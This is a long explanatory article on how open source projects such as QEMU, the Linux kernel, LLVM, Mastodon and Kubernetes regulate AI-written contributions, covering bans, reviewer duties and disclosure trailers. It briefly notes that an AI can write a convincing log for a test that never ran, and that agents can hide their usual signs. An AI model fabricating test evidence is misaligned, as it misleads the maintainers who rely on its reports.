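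Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell that some code is so specific to QEMU that there is almost no chance it was accidentally copied. Bonzini gave the example of QEMU code that has to follow changes in the Linux kernel while those changes are still under review. A person would have designed the original code, and AI would only adjust it. Bonzini also wanted to allow repetitive code that a model generates from a specification written by the contributor.

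These are good reasons to think that some larger changes carry little risk, but they don't really answer Maydell's question of who should decide. A project-wide list of low-risk cases would have met both concerns, though Bonzini thought at least one of his examples varied too much for a general permission. An earlier draft from September 2025, *docs/code-provenance*, barred maintainers from granting exceptions for their own patches, but QEMU adopted a version without that safeguard.

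Maydell was also unenthusiastic about AI-written documentation. He pointed out that code has to compile and pass tests, whereas only human readers can catch an error in documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and a model that works backwards from the code can describe only what the code does. Tsirkin valued AI as a help to non-native English writers. Maydell didn't object to using AI to correct or translate a person's own text, only to using it to draft text from scratch.

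### What QEMU's rule says now

QEMU's developers replaced the ban in December 2026, about six months after Bonzini's proposal. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report of 7 December, they now accept AI-generated code if submitters mark it with the "AI-used-for" trailer and take responsibility for it. Large changes are still not allowed because the developers haven't agreed on them. OpenNET mentions neither a 20-line limit nor exceptions by individual maintainers, so the developers may have dropped those parts of the proposal.

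The rule is stricter about communication. Only a person may open a bug report, send a pull request or write to the mailing list, and they must write the text themselves. AI may correct their grammar, much as Maydell had suggested for documentation, and people may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. In September, Bennée had written that QEMU did not ban LLMs in its bug tracker, and had asked reporters only to disclose their use, check the output and cut unhelpful passages. Within a few months, QEMU had tightened its rule on communication while loosening the one on code.

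In May, *AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills* (Bennée, 2026) combined Bonzini's proposal with a draft of AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for instructions. The developers later put the new rule in this file. An agent may therefore read the rule even if its user never opens the contributor guide, although nothing forces the agent to follow it.

### Do bans bind only the honest?

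None of these projects or hosts has a dependable way to tell who wrote a patch. SourceHut's staff won't use detection tools or search for covert AI use. They rely on users' honesty, as they do when they offer financial aid without asking for proof of need, but they will suspend users they find have deceived them. Codeberg does not plan to spend much time on automatic scanning either.

QEMU's old ban let maintainers reject a patch on suspicion that it was AI-written, but such suspicions are becoming less reliable. Bennée writes that AI slop in the bug tracker has become harder to identify as the reports have become more plausible. One account stood out because it opened 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes, but somebody who sends one patch a month would not stand out this way. Codeberg has also seen people wrongly accuse contributors of using LLMs, while other contributors do use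 them and tell them to hide the usual signs.

A ban can reduce the amount of AI-written code in a project while making the remainder harder to trace. Suppose two people each send a five-line fix written by a model to a project that bans AI-written code. One discloses this, and the maintainer rejects the patch. The other signs off without mentioning the model, and the maintainer merges it. If a copyright complaint arrives later, the undisclosed code will be harder to find.

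How much undetected AI-written code matters depends on the reason for the ban. A single undetected patch could create the legal problem that NetBSD's developers want to avoid, though accepting fewer AI-written patches should still lower the risk. Berrangé seems to have expected some to get through, since he proposed only that QEMU should not "knowingly" accept AI-generated code. If the aim is to save reviewers' time, a ban can work fairly well without perfect detection, because maintainers can quickly close submissions that are obviously AI-written. A well-disguised patch from someone who understands it may take no longer to review than any other.

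Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether it matters who wrote a patch if a project really cares about the patch's quality. This is a reasonable challenge to bans based on quality, but it has less bearing on bans based on provenance or ethics, because good code can still be copied, and generating it takes just as much energy as generating bad code.

Yang and colleagues found that a ban saves maintainers from arguing about the same boundary in each review. The maintainer can point to the rule instead of explaining why a patch isn't worth reading. Defenders of bans generally don't claim that bans catch everyone who breaks them. Bans also mean that fewer people can take part, which may most affect contributors who depend on AI to write in English.

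Others see a ban as a way to set a norm. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that these policies are meant to shape social norms and that other projects have missed this. When SourceHut's staff explain enforcement, they first say that they have made clear that AI-assisted projects are not welcome and that they hope reasonable people will go elsewhere. This is plausible, since most contributors presumably want to stay on good terms with the maintainers. But none of these defenders gives figures on how many contributors comply, and compliance would be hard to measure for the same reason that bans are hard to enforce.

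### Which bans have lasted

Like QEMU, Libreboot replaced a full ban with restricted permission. The project, which makes free replacements for the firmware that starts a computer, ended its ban in November 2026. Its developers now aim to reduce AI-generated contributions but allow exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

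The bans at Gentoo, NetBSD and Zig were still in place when researchers and analysts surveyed project policies in 2026. Newer bans include those at the two code hosts and one at OpenJDK, the main open source version of the Java platform, which OpenNET also notes. After a mailing-list discussion in September, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict "NOT ALLOWED" policy for QGIS, a mapping program, but it isn't yet a rule.

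The Linux kernel's developers appear to disagree. Torvalds called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Yet maintainers of the kernel's staging area now reject AI-generated patches, according to Linux Magazine (2026). The staging area holds drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards, and newcomers often practise on them. Whatever the maintainers' reasons, the ban keeps some of the easier work for people who are learning.

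The outcomes only loosely fit the idea that the reasons for a ban affect how long it lasts. QEMU's developers treated their ban as a temporary response to legal risk and relaxed it once the risk seemed smaller. SourceHut's staff adopted theirs in the same year because of ethical objections that better tools would not resolve. NetBSD's ban is a counterexample because it also rests on concerns about provenance, but its developers have kept it.

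## What must the human submitter do where AI is allowed?

When QEMU's developers dropped their ban, they joined the larger group of projects that accept AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it. These projects use similar words for the person's duties, mostly "review", "understand" and "responsible", but the duties themselves differ. Maintainers can verify that a submitter has met some of them, but have to trust the submitter on others.

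### The kernel's four duties

The Linux kernel's document on AI coding assistants is short. As released with Linux 7.0, the Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line and makes the human submitter responsible for four things:

- reviewing all AI-generated code
- ensuring that the contribution meets the kernel's licensing requirements
- adding their own sign-off
- taking full responsibility for the contribution

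The rule requires a person to add the sign-off line. Coding agents often write the commit message as well as the code, so without the rule an agent could easily sign for a person who had never opened the patch.

The duty to review goes further than the DCO, which covers only the right to submit the code. If an agent had written the three-line driver fix from the first section, the submitter would have to read all three lines before sending them. But the document doesn't define a review or require a record of one, so a submitter who glanced at the patch and one who spent an afternoon tracing what happens to each kind of packet could both believe they had complied.

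The code must be compatible with the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GPL, and files must carry the right SPDX identifier, a standard line that names the licence. Adding the identifier is easy, but ensuring compatibility is harder, for the reason Bonzini gave at QEMU, and the kernel document doesn't describe a way to spot copied code.

"Full responsibility" is the broadest and vaguest duty. It could cover the right to submit a contribution, its correctness and its maintenance. If so, people who use AI accept in writing a duty to maintain their work that other kernel contributors have only by custom. The kernel developers probably didn't intend this difference, since they otherwise tell AI users to follow the standard process.

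A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, adds a fifth duty to these four. Submitters must understand everything they send and be able to defend it. The guidelines apply when a tool created a meaningful amount of the contribution, including its commit message. They don't apply to spelling corrections, simple autocomplete, renamed variables or reformatting. Until July 2026 the two documents didn't link to each other, so a contributor could read the first four duties without learning of the fifth.

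### How the kernel's rules came about

In June 2025, kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that he had used an LLM to write a kernel patch. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. David Alan Gilbert then proposed that submitters disclose the tools they used, and Levin drafted a proposal with configuration files and guidelines for coding assistants. Vlastimil Babka thought Levin's proposal was premature. He feared that if the project configured the tools before it had rules for people, submitters would assume that the configuration took care of everything. Lorenzo Stoakes asked for an official policy and suggested discussing it at the annual Maintainers Summit.

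Several developers thought the sign-off already covered most of the problem. When Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether a patch met the Linux Foundation's "quite vague" guidance on AI, Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off served that purpose. Steve Rostedt wanted to document that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. This would have added a claim about competence to a statement about rights. The developers instead put the duty to understand the code in the companion guidelines and left the DCO unchanged.

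Corbet doubted that either approach would reassure maintainers. People who submit LLM-generated patches are no better placed than maintainers to judge the code's copyright status. Maintainers had also spent years dealing with contributors who clearly didn't understand their own patches, and he thought a written requirement to understand them was unlikely to deter such contributors.

LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reports on the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo on 10 December 2025, where Levin described a consensus that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, that maintainers may accept or reject AI-generated work as they see fit, and that submitters should disclose their tools in some way. Rostedt raised the possibility that a court might rule against a model years after the kernel had accepted its code. Ted Ts'o replied that developers could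 already submit code without their employers' permission, and that this had almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina wasn't fully reassured, because AI makes it so much easier to produce code.

The maintainers had little experience with LLM-written code. Torvalds called the problems with it purely hypothetical, since little of it had reached the kernel. Only about four people raised their hands when asked who used LLMs for coding.

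Levin then drafted the rules as a section of the kernel's README file, making the human submitter responsible only for the sign-off. Jonathan Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, worried that instructions for AI would dominate a file meant for people and suggested a separate document. In *README*, Levin posted a longer version that also required the submitter to review all generated code and take full responsibility. Nobody in the thread discussed the additions. Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody objected, and later reported that nobody had. The wording fits the consensus at the summit, but the kernel's developers don't seem to have debated what "reviewing" or "full responsibility" would require.

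No one promised to enforce it, either. LWN reported that Levin said at the summit he would not try to enforce the request for an "Assisted-by" trailer, which discloses AI help in the commit message. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) makes the broader claim that he did not commit to enforcing the document. The document does not set a penalty for a submitter who skips the review.

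Enforcement is therefore up to individual maintainers. Under the companion guidelines, they may treat an AI-generated patch like any other, ask for more tests or a fuller explanation, review it after human-written work, or reject it outright. If the submitter can't defend the patch, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. According to the commit history of the Linux kernel (2026), Dave Hansen strengthened the draft after people worried that it wouldn't let maintainers act forcefully enough against AI slop. Hansen also wrote that the guidelines contain "no new or unique rules". Maintainers could always refuse a patch, but now they can cite the guidelines when they do.

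### The procedure for bugs found with AI

After Linux 7.0, the developers added a nine-step procedure for bugs that an AI assistant finds. It is far more specific than the four duties, and most of it applies to the assistant rather than its user.

Suppose an assistant notices that the driver might crash on empty packets. The Linux kernel documentation requires the assistant to first read the full process documentation, not just passages found by keyword search, and record which commit it examined. It should then try to write a reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, in this case by sending the driver an empty packet. If the bug turns out not to be real, the assistant should stop.

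If the bug is real, the assistant must also write a fix. The developers reason that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it, and will do so better in the same session, while its earlier reasoning is still available. The assistant builds the kernel with the fix and runs the reproducer again. If the driver still crashes, the assistant discards the fix and tries another. The fix must not add build warnings and must pass the kernel's style checker.

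The assistant then commits the fix with a detailed message but no sign-off, and looks up the maintainers who should receive it. It must state plainly if it couldn't build or test the fix or produce a reproducer. It assesses whether the bug is a security vulnerability, because vulnerabilities follow a different reporting route. It then hands everything to the human for review, since the assistant "must never send anything itself".

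The developers explain that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Willy Tarreau had made a similar complaint in April 2026 when he proposed requirements for AI-assisted security reports. He wrote that reports nobody has checked by hand often lack context and speculate about the bug's impact (quoted by Greg Kroah-Hartman, 2026, in *Documentation*). Reports in which a person has verified both the bug and the fix typically meet the kernel's standards.

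The procedure should make a maintainer's work easier, because a reproducer lets them see the crash instead of trusting a description. But the assistant may verify a fix by repeating its whole analysis instead of running a reproducer, in which case the same model may be checking its own work. A reproducer also tests only the case it was written for. The driver fix would pass because empty packets no longer cause a crash, even though it also discards rare valid packets, which users complained about two months later. Somebody has to know which packets are valid to catch that mistake, and the procedure leaves this to the human's final review.

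Kroah-Hartman was already working in a similar way. It's FOSS reports that he used AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input to make it fail, on the kernel's file-sharing code and submitted fixes for the potential problems he found. Although he is a very experienced maintainer and took responsibility for the patches, he told reviewers to verify everything independently before trusting it.

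### Understanding the code and explaining it

Other projects ask contributors more directly to understand what they submit. In 2025, the developers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, already expected contributors to review generated code closely enough to answer questions about it. They expanded the rule in January 2026, after Reid Kleckner reported positive feedback from the project council in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026). Under the current policy, contributors must read and review everything an LLM has written before asking anyone else to look at it. They are always the author and are "fully accountable".

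LLVM's contributors must also judge whether a change is worth reviewing, a requirement with no equivalent among the kernel's four duties. The project's golden rule is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. The developers call a contribution that fails this test "extractive", a term they take from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A submitter could read and understand every line of a 3,000-line cleanup, and be right that it works, yet still break the rule if nobody needed it.

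Fedora, a Linux distribution, similarly requires contributors to vouch for the "quality, license compliance, and utility" of what they submit (Brooks, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, 2025). Its council approved the policy in October 2025 (LWN, *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy*, 2025). The policy doesn't explicitly tell contributors to read or understand the code, but they couldn't honestly vouch for its quality without doing so.

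Fedora also makes the people who accept contributions accountable. AI may help a reviewer, but it may not be the sole or final judge of whether a contribution is good. If an automated system accepts a change, the person who authorised that action is accountable for it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also develops open source software, requires contributors to understand the code they submit. Its February 2026 policy explains that when they don't, the maintainer reviewing the code ends up rewriting it. Briefly's *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs* quotes a request not to send anything the contributor hasn't "thoroughly understood, reviewed, and tested". The EFF considered a complete ban on LLMs impractical to enforce because so many people now use them.

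Mastodon's *AI Contribution Policy* holds the human contributor solely responsible. It is based on the policy of CloudNativePG, a tool for running PostgreSQL databases, which does the same. Submitters must understand every line and be able to explain why they chose a particular implementation. "The AI generated it and it works for me" is never an acceptable answer. Submitters who can't guarantee where AI-generated code came from must not submit it. This is stricter than clause (b) of the DCO, under which people certify the origin of earlier work only to the best of their knowledge.

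Several projects also restrict AI in conversation, partly so that the answers show what the submitter knows. In the 2025 kernel discussion, David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who would simply pass his questions to the tool that wrote the patch. Mastodon's developers forbid this, except for translation to and from English. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of computers, has a similar rule. Its *Updates to the AI usage policy* requires contributors to reply to reviewers without relying on AI and bans AI-generated commit messages. The EFF wants humans to write comments and documentation. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, but allows AI for translation or copy-editing.

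Since December 2025, LLVM has also barred everyone from using AI to fix issues labeled "good first issue", which are meant to help newcomers get to know the code. LLVM's *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (2025) explains that an AI-generated fix defeats the purpose of the exercise. These issues are generally not urgent, so the project loses little by waiting for a person to fix them. The rule applies even to an expert who fully understands an AI-written fix and is willing to maintain it, so it is not a rule about accountability.

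### The same accountability whatever the tool

Some maintainers see no need for special duties when contributors use AI. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a popular collection of settings and add-ons for the Zsh command line, put quality first and ask for the same accountability whatever tool a contributor used. Yang and colleagues stress that projects with this approach are reasserting their existing quality standards and limits on reviewers' time, and should not be labelled "supportive" of AI.

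Concrete CMS, a system for managing websites, has a similar policy. If a contributor can't explain a submission, the policy treats this as "a quality and ownership problem, not an AI problem". Contributors should read every line, remove whatever they can't explain and try the change in a real environment, which the policy says good contributors already do. Reviewers may still ask for more explanation or testing when a contribution looks heavily AI-assisted.

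In a comment on Corbet's article, Tarreau argued that a project can hardly demand more from someone who used an AI assistant than from someone who got help from a friend or coworker. But he found it unacceptable for a submitter to be unable to discuss the change, whether it came from an LLM, another person or another project. Another commenter objected that a coworker can learn from a reviewer's corrections, whereas an LLM will repeat its mistakes and the contributor will have to keep fixing them.

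Tarreau's position seems right for judging a finished patch, because a bug does the same damage whoever wrote it. It is less convincing as a guide to how closely a maintainer should look. Prompting a model can take far less thought than writing a patch with a friend's help, so a maintainer who holds every patch to the same standard can still have good reason to ask more questions about an AI-written one.

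### Which duties can a maintainer check?

Maintainers can check claims about how the code behaves by building the patch, running the tests and trying the reproducer. A test log helps if it shows exactly what the submitter ran, so that the maintainer or the project's own test machines can repeat it. Otherwise the maintainer can't rely on it, because an AI can write a convincing log for a test that never took place. LLVM's developers give an example of stronger evidence, a pull request that included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. They call this a strong signal of value and correctness.

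Such checks don't depend on trusting the submitter, but they reveal little about that person, because an agent can produce a working reproducer and a passing test for someone who understands neither. The checks also cover only what somebody thought to test.

Understanding is harder to check, but maintainers can test it by asking questions. With the driver fix, they might ask why the code rejects packets below a certain length and whether any valid packet could be that short. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) says contributors must know why their code works, and that maintainers will close a pull request if its author can't personally explain the AI-generated changes.

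A maintainer can learn more from a bad answer than from a good one. A submitter who can't say what the length check does almost certainly hasn't understood the patch, but one who explains it well may have understood it all along, studied it only after being asked, or asked a chatbot. Rules against AI-written replies are meant to prevent the last of these, but a maintainer can't see how an email or comment was written. Questioning submitters also takes up maintainers' time, which these policies are supposed to save.

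The duty to review comes first in the kernel's list and is the hardest to verify. The developers of Palaeoverse, a set of software tools for studying fossils, ask contributors to declare that they have reviewed all AI-generated code and that it passes the tests on their own computer. A maintainer can rerun the tests but can't tell from the code alone how carefully the contributor reviewed it, and has to take their word for it. This matters more for larger patches. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, that one of the project's leaders generated with Claude Code. It prompted more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

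A maintainer who finds a bug, even an obvious one, also can't conclude that the submitter skipped the review. At the Maintainers Summit, Jens Axboe described giving a five-line patch with a known fault to three human reviewers. None of them found the fault, a reversed condition, but an AI review tool did. This is one anecdote, so it doesn't show how often reviewers miss such faults.

Licensing is hard for both maintainers and submitters to check. A maintainer can confirm that the right licence label is present and may recognise a copied passage, but otherwise has to rely on the submitter, who may not know whether the contribution contains copied material. Kubernetes also wants contributors to be able to maintain what they submit, but maintainers find out whether contributors will do so only when something breaks after the merge.

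In the survey of 281 policies, those that Hora and colleagues classed as requiring high human involvement include some duties that a maintainer can verify and others that depend entirely on the submitter's honesty. The number of policies in that class therefore doesn't show how many rely on honesty alone.

### What happens when a submitter falls short

| Project | Response under its rules |
|---|---|
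| Linux kernel | Maintainers may ask for more tests or explanation, lower the patch's priority, or reject it without detailed review |
| LLVM | Maintainers post a standard request for justification, may label the submission "extractive", and can ask moderators to lock the discussion |
| Kubernetes | Maintainers close the pull request if the author can't explain it or won't engage directly |
| Mastodon | Maintainers close the pull request if they suspect the author doesn't understand it; repeated violations can lead to a ban |
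| EFF | Project leads may decide that a submission isn't reasonably reviewable |
| Fedora | People report suspected violations privately to the Fedora Council; the policy names no penalty |

Most of these responses don't require proof that the submitter broke a rule. Mastodon's maintainers can act if they suspect that a submitter doesn't understand a pull request, and they can close one that looks low-effort without giving a technical critique. At LLVM, the submitter has to justify why the change deserves a review. This is a sensible way to handle duties that nobody can verify, because maintainers can decline to spend more time without establishing what happened on someone else's computer. Hora and colleagues note that the Rust compiler team similarly lets reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright.

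Maintainers may turn away people who did the work but write awkwardly or lack confidence. LLVM's process reduces this risk somewhat by starting with a standard message that requests changes. The submitter can respond by making the patch smaller, simpler or more useful, and moderators become involved only if that fails. LLVM's developers also acknowledge that nobody can weigh these qualities objectively, so they leave the decision to the project's maintainers. Mastodon's small team offers less of a second chance and says it would rather spend its time on contributors who understand the project.

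Nearly all of these penalties apply before a patch is merged. LLVM's developers say they will remove code that turns out to infringe copyright, but none of the six projects sets a specific penalty for a submitter whose AI-written patch passes review and then breaks something. The kernel's maintainers can still use the informal sanctions they had before AI.

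## What is disclosure of AI use for, and do contributors comply?

A maintainer can't see how carefully a submitter reviewed a patch, but can ask whether AI helped write it. Almost half of the 281 policies in the survey require submitters to disclose this. Maintainers want the information for several purposes, and a disclosure note may be useful for only some of them.

### Reviewing, tracing and counting

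Disclosure is mainly meant to help maintainers review AI-generated code, according to Hora and Robbes. The maintainers of ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, say it helps them "perform appropriate reviews". For this purpose, the name of the model matters less than what it did. The submitter of the driver fix could truthfully report using AI whether it only corrected the English in the commit message or wrote the length check. In the first case, the maintainer could read the code as usual. In the second, if the submitter never thought about which packets are valid, the maintainer would need to work that out.

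One kernel developer wanted trailers that showed this difference. The developer's examples, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Brauner (2026), ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

A disclosure can also help developers trace code years later. When Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, asked why the project wanted the names of specific tools, Corbet (2026) gave two reasons from memory. If a court ruled against a particular model, or if one turned out to be prone to certain security faults, developers could find the commits it might have affected. Corbet wouldn't guess whether the names would ever prove useful for either purpose. Tracing requires the model's name and version, preferably in the commit message rather than the pull request description, because the commit message stays with the code if the project leaves its hosting site.

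The kernel project asks for disclosure because, according to its own document, this "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". A plain yes or no would be enough for a count if nearly everyone answered. In September 2026 Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for the unusual size of a test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a trailer that could settle the question. But a count would have shown only how many patches had the trailer, which may be far fewer than the number that involved AI.

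### "Assisted-by", from model names to "LLM"

The kernel's first format came from Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs*, the December 2025 patch that created its document on AI. Submitters were to name the AI tool and model version, then any specialised analysis programs, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". They were not to list ordinary tools such as compilers and text editors. The format was reasonable for tracing code, but reviewers could not see from it what the AI had done.

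The rule was also easy to miss. The kernel's main guide for submitters didn't mention it until the end of March, when Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, added a short passage, hoping that "a few more contributors will see it". The passage warned that failure to acknowledge an advanced coding tool "may impede the acceptance of your work". This wording was stronger than that of the AI document, which said only that contributions "should" include the trailer.

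Linux 7.0 came out two weeks later. Of its 14,251 commits, 31 (about 0.2%) carried the trailer. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) also found it on 105 of more than 12,000 commits waiting for the next version. He wrote that many contributors had clearly not been adding it when they should.

On 1 July, Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that model names provided "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. In his original proposal, he had also said that a bare label would still alert reviewers who wanted to take special care (*[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, Brauner).

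Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed the next day to remove the requirement altogether. He objected that not everyone followed it, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody was clear about why the project wanted the information. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in reply that the kernel's separate guidelines on tool-generated content would still ask for disclosure. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered the first objection in a message quoted by Stoakes (2026): "Then let's move to get people to follow it." Ted Ts'o didn't want to require model names either, but his reason, in a message quoted by Chehab (2026), was that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public.

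Brauner's shorter trailer became the compromise. It did not name the model, although Corbet had said developers would need that detail to trace one model's code. If a court ruled against a model, developers would have a list of labelled commits but would have to ask each submitter which model they had used. The trailer also did not record how the submitter had used AI, which Laurent Pinchart thought most people in the discussion considered the most important information.

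Konstantin Ryabitsev, another developer, had found an easy way to include this information by teaching his coding agent to write trailers such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", but he didn't ask the project to adopt this format. Brauner would have preferred each part of the kernel to set its own rule rather than have a general one.

Corbet hesitated to apply the change without a consensus. In *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026), he asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been stripping the trailers from patches before merging them. Some submitters who followed the rule therefore appear in the kernel's history to have ignored it. By September the Linux kernel documentation included the shorter form, along with an instruction for AI assistants to add the trailer themselves when they committed a bug fix.

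### Why the kernel's maintainers gave up on the trailer

The compromise lasted only a few months, until the kernel's maintainers agreed at their annual summit in Prague on 8 October 2026 to drop the trailer. Shortly before the release of Linux 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 commits with the trailer out of 18,533 (about 10%), according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

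That share was nearly fifty times as high as in Linux 7.0, released six months earlier. More developers may have used AI, more of those who used it may have followed the rule, or fewer may have objected to the shorter trailer. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor measure of AI's growing role.

Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10%, because a contributor who used AI for one patch out of twenty would count as a user. But LWN also thought the true share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher than the trailers suggested.

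Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit that they used the tools, and he worried that a mandatory trailer might discourage people from using them. Few maintainers were asking submitters about AI. Corbet told the meeting that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it.

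Shuah Khan still found the trailer useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" trailer instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. People who write their own code would at least have a reason to add such a label, but it would also encourage others to lie about using AI.

The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the trailer in July, now supported its removal, as did several other prominent maintainers. As of 16 October, nobody had merged the patch, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

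Slashdot overstated the decision by reporting in its headline that maintainers could submit AI-generated code "without declaring it". Levin's patch would leave the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged, and the maintainers still want to know how a submitter made a patch. LWN's report, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), describes a suggestion to put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches.

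A cover letter gives reviewers what they need, but it isn't much use for tracing or counting because it isn't part of any commit. The mailing list archive keeps it, but someone investigating a faulty line would first have to find the right email. A single patch like the driver fix normally has no cover letter.

A free-form note can be much more informative than a trailer, though. That month, Torvalds shared code he had developed with Anthropic's Claude Code and explained that the assistant had written the implementation, tests and initial documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction. He had run the benchmarks himself. A reviewer could tell from this which parts had received the least human attention.

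A critic complains on the blog LPAR that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. The loss is real but smaller than it seems, because only a tenth of commits carried the trailer, so developers could already infer very little from its absence.

Pinchart argued that the project should set clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write code in assembly language. He said he wanted people to understand their work, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument against banning AI, but Pinchart was asking for a way to disclose its use. A submitter who understands a patch can still tell the maintainer how it was made.

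### Trailers, scales and thresholds

Other projects ask for very different disclosures, and Hora and colleagues found no common convention. RustPython's maintainers want the tool's name and the extent of its use in both the pull request description and the commit message. They also specify a trailer that includes the model version, much like the kernel's first format.

By contrast, contributors to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, must remove any trailer that credits an LLM as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". The maintainers presumably don't want contributors to share responsibility with a machine, but the rule also removes a trace of AI use that coding agents often leave by default. Python's own developers appreciate disclosure in the pull request description but don't require it.

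A few projects use a three-level scale to disclose AI use. The maintainers of PicoClaw, who built much of their project with AI, and of Kornia, an image-processing library, ask the submitter to choose a level. SHAP, a library for explaining the predictions of machine learning models, uses an instruction file to have Claude keep the record itself.

| Project | Most AI | Intermediate | Least AI |
|---|---|---|---|
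| PicoClaw | AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it | AI wrote a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly | The contributor led, with suggestions from AI or no AI at all |
| Kornia | An agent produced most of the code or the pull request | AI helped, for example with autocomplete, refactoring or drafts | No AI |
| SHAP | Claude wrote the solution independently | Claude implemented what the user directed | Claude gave guidance, and the user implemented it |

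PicoClaw's scale is more useful to reviewers than to researchers. Someone who picks its lowest level may or may not have used AI, so the answers can't be used to count AI-assisted pull requests. A submitter who picks the highest level also claims to have reviewed the code, and the scale has no option for AI-written code that nobody has read. Kornia's scale separates AI use from none, but a single autocomplete suggestion and a complete first draft can fall into the same category. Its maintainers acknowledge that the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated is fuzzy and promise not to penalise anyone over it.

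Many policies require disclosure only above a vague threshold. Contributors to the budgeting app Actual must disclose AI use if AI produced a "significant" portion of their work. Hugo, a website generator, uses the word "substantial", and Oh My Zsh uses "meaningfully". Suppose AI wrote one line of the three-line driver fix, the one containing the length check. One submitter might call this a minor contribution because a person typed most of the patch, while another might say that AI supplied the whole idea. Both would be answering honestly, and the maintainer couldn't tell which standard they had used.

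The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, have tried to define "substantial". They consider the amount and complexity of the code, the contributor's experience with the project, the part of the engine the code affects, and the risk of merging it. They presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. Few other policies give contributors a numerical threshold.

Godot's maintainers justify the limit partly by saying that such short changes can't be copyrighted. Even if that is right, length is a poor guide to correctness. The driver fix is well under the limit, yet it makes the kernel drop valid packets.

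Some maintainers ask about every use of AI, so that submitters don't have to judge which uses are significant. The maintainers of Keras, a machine learning library, require disclosure from anyone who used a coding agent "in any capacity" to create a pull request. But a "yes" without details could mean anything from a renamed variable to a patch that the submitter never opened.

### Reasons to stay silent

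Disclosing AI use may put submitters at a disadvantage. The kernel's guidelines, for example, let maintainers put off an AI-generated patch until they have dealt with human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on a survey of 239 practitioners, probably the same survey Rahman and colleagues used. Most respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less. They looked more closely at the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. However, they reported much the same range of checks and technical reasons for abandoning a review as for human-written code.

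Disclosure probably disadvantages newcomers most, because reviewers can't look to their past work for reassurance. Rahman and colleagues found that visible human effort affects whether reviewers respond with mentoring, constructive feedback, audit-like scrutiny or rejection. A newcomer might therefore do better to describe specifically what they tested and changed than to add only an AI label.

Contributors who don't disclose their use of AI can often avoid detection. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that some agents work through their own bot accounts and others sign their commit messages, but many change code under the developer's identity and leave no marker.

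Some maintainers try to change this calculation by promising not to punish disclosure. The developers of Electron, a framework for desktop apps, say they want disclosure to help with reviews, not "to police tool usage". The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, say there is "no penalty" for using AI, but they will reject a pull request if they suspect that its author has hidden AI use.

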